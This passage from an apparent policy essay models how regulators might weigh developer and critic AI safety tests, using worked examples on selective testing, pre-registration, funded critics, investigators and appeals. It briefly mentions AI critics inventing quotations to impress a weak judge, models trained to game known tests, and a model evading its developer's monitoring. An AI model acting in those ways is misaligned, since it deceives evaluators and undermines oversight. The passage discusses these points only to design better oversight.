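Developers can also test more cheaply than critics, and they have more to gain. In the fishing company's lawsuit, one side's lower sampling cost was enough to bias the award, even though both sides valued a dollar equally. A developer and a critic may value the same change in a regulator's opinion very differently, which adds to the bias.

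Suppose a regulator scores a system's risk from 0 to 100 in the way that court set damages, by averaging the developer's lowest test result and the critic's highest. The true score is 50, and each test is equally likely to give any result in the range. If each test costs a side *c* and each point of the final score is worth *V* to it, the final score on average differs from the truth by

5[√(*c*D/*V*D) − √(*c*C/*V*C)],

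where D stands for the developer and C for the critic. Only the ratio of cost to stake matters.

Suppose a test costs the developer $10,000 and each point is worth $1 million to it. The critic pays $90,000 per test because it has to reconstruct the developer's set-up from outside. Each point is worth only $10,000 to the critic. The developer runs 50 tests on average and shows a score of 1. The critic runs one or two and shows 70. The regulator concludes that the risk is 35.5.

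| Change | Developer shows | Critic shows | Regulator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70 | 35.5 |
| Access cuts the critic's cost to $10,000 per test | 1 | 90 | 45.5 |
| The critic gains $1 million per point | 1 | 97 | 49 |
| Both | 1 | 99 | 50 |

Access removes about two thirds of the bias in this example. Giving the critic a larger stake removes more, but it requires paying someone a great deal to make systems look dangerous. The regulator would then reach the right average only because two extreme exaggerations cancelled out. If a few alarming test results were far above the rest, the exaggerations would not cancel.

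A better remedy is to stop the selection by requiring the developer to register each test before running it and to report every result. Its 50 tests would then average about 50, with a typical error of four points, and the regulator would not need to know anybody's costs. This rule is easier to enforce on tests that run on the developer's computers than on conversations with experts, because the computers keep records that an investigator with internal access could check.

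However, a developer that must report everything has less reason to test at all, as Xu and Suen's model predicts. The regulator would have to combine the register with a list of tests that every developer must run. Developers can train their models to do well on known tests, so the critic and the investigator should be free to add new ones.

### When almost every search finds nothing

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates is strongest when there is a lot of evidence to find on both sides, but serious dangers may be rare. If each search succeeds 2% of the time, two advocates cost as much as 2 searches, and a single investigator costs as much as 2.04. Advocates save only about 2%, which should hardly influence the choice of procedure.

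When findings are rare, an advocate paid only for winning would need a fee of about 51 times the cost of a search. A reward that large would encourage false alarms, because a critic could probably invent a plausible danger more easily than find a real one. Trained AI critics have already invented quotations to impress a weak judge.

The regulator could instead pay for demonstrations that an independent laboratory can repeat, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. This works for dangers that can be shown directly, such as a model that evades its developer's monitoring. The critic would also need a fixed budget for arguments that can't be demonstrated this way, such as that a developer has misunderstood a long-term risk.

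But it is hard to tell whether an investigator on a fixed budget is working. If only one search in fifty succeeds, an investigator who does nothing looks almost the same as one who searches carefully. A regulator could check by planting known faults in some test systems. If a careful search finds a planted fault 80% of the time, a careful investigator will miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, while an idle one will always miss them. The repeated measurements in Gujarat checked auditors in the same way.

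### A mixed design

A regulator could use these remedies to combine the two procedures. It could put the burden of proof on the developer, fund a critic with access, appoint an investigator whom neither side chooses or pays, and let the losing side appeal. Each measure addresses a different fault, and a made-up example gives an idea of how much each could add.

This example uses the same 1,000 systems, of which 50 are dangerous, but now the evidence can be misleading. Releasing a dangerous system is still 50 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Developers write convincing safety cases for 80% of the safe systems and for 40% of the dangerous ones, where they have overlooked or downplayed something. The critic exposes 60% of these flawed cases but also wrongly discredits 5% of the sound ones. The investigator then examines the systems whose safety cases survive and finds half of the remaining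 dangerous ones. It blocks a system only if another laboratory can repeat its finding, so it never blocks a safe one.

| Procedure | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems blocked | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Block everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Release systems with a convincing safety case | 20 | 190 | 1,190 |
| Safety case and investigator | 10 | 190 | 690 |
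| Safety case and critic | 8 | 228 | 628 |
| Safety case, critic and investigator | 4 | 228 | 428 |

With these figures, a regulator that relied on safety cases alone would do worse than one that blocked every system. A convincing case lowers the probability of danger from 5% to 2.6%, which is still too high when a mistake would do so much harm. Safety cases become useful once someone else has tried to find flaws in them.

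#### The burden on the developer

Placing the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to test its system and explain the results, and removes the advantage of staying silent. It also blocks safe systems that the developer cannot prove safe, 190 of them in the example. The rule requires a decision maker with the power to refuse release. The pledges in the White House accord are voluntary, so a company that fails to show its model is safe can release it anyway.

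#### The funded critic

The critic gains from finding omissions, and a one-sided report involves no one with that incentive. Access makes the critic's work easier and lets it see the private version of a claim like "not yet by a factor of 2". In return, the regulator has to accept more false alarms (38 here) and a greater risk that secrets leak. Letting the developer reply would expose some of the false alarms, just as rebuttals exposed AI critics that were bluffing.

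The critic needs to be independent of the developer too. A developer that paid its own critic could hire a weak one, lose a few minor points and win the hearing. The regulator could instead pay the critic from a levy on all developers. Finding qualified people may be harder than funding the work. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to a little over half a year's work for one person, and even ten times that effort would be small for a large AI company. But few people outside the companies have the skills, and the critics and investigators for each major developer would have to be recruited from the same small group.

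#### The investigator whom neither side chooses

The investigator examines what the critic did not, and it can report favorable findings that a critic would leave out. The regulator could make the investigator independent of the developer by copying the random assignment and central fund used in Gujarat. But random assignment needs a long list of competent evaluators, and Anthropic has so far named only three. The regulator would also have to check for conflicts of interest, which took up half the selectors' time when a court appointed scientists in the breast implant cases. These checks could take longer in AI, where evaluators and developers share offices and friends.

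A second searcher is useful to the extent that it finds problems the first one misses. In the example, the investigator catches half of the dangerous systems that the critic misses. If both used the same tests and came from the same small community, the investigator might find almost nothing new. A regulator should therefore prefer an investigator with different methods to a slightly better one who thinks like the critic.

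The investigator should probably search for evidence rather than referee between the two sides. Of the 50 systems that the critic stops in the example, 38 are safe and 12 are dangerous. Letting somebody overrule the critic helps only if that person is right more than about 94% of the time. A referee who is wrong 10% of the time would return 34 safe systems to the market but also release about one dangerous system, which would do more damage than delaying the 34 safe ones.

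#### The right of appeal

An appeal protects against a regulator that has grown too close to the industry or too afraid of it. If one regulator in ten approves everything, average damage in the example rises from 428 to about 635. Appeals could prevent that entire increase if a higher body reversed every approval that went against the evidence on record. This works only if the record includes the redacted evidence, so the higher body must be able to read it in private.

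A developer with billions at stake will appeal almost any refusal, while a critic on a fixed budget may let a bad approval stand to save money for the next case. The regulator would therefore have to fund the critic's appeals separately, but another body should control the money because the appeals would be against the regulator's own decisions.

Appeals against an approval must also come before the release. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep monitoring systems after release, and that regulators withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. That is possible while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public.

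#### The price in time

Every part of this design adds delay, which may cost more than the salaries. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, sixteen weeks later, when the company already had newer ones. A trial with two written cases, an investigation and an appeal could easily take longer. If the regulator blocks releases in the meantime, the delay hurts developers and their customers, and a country that does this alone may lose business to others. If the regulator allows releases, the verdict will be about a system that people have already used for months.

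The critic and the investigator could follow a model through training, as Feakins and colleagues want for safety cases in general, so that most objections are on record before the developer asks for approval. They could also examine the parts that successive models share, such as the monitoring system, and reserve the full hearing for models that differ substantially from earlier ones. But permanent access would make the investigator more familiar with the developer's staff, so the regulator would have to rotate investigators and lose some of their experience each time.
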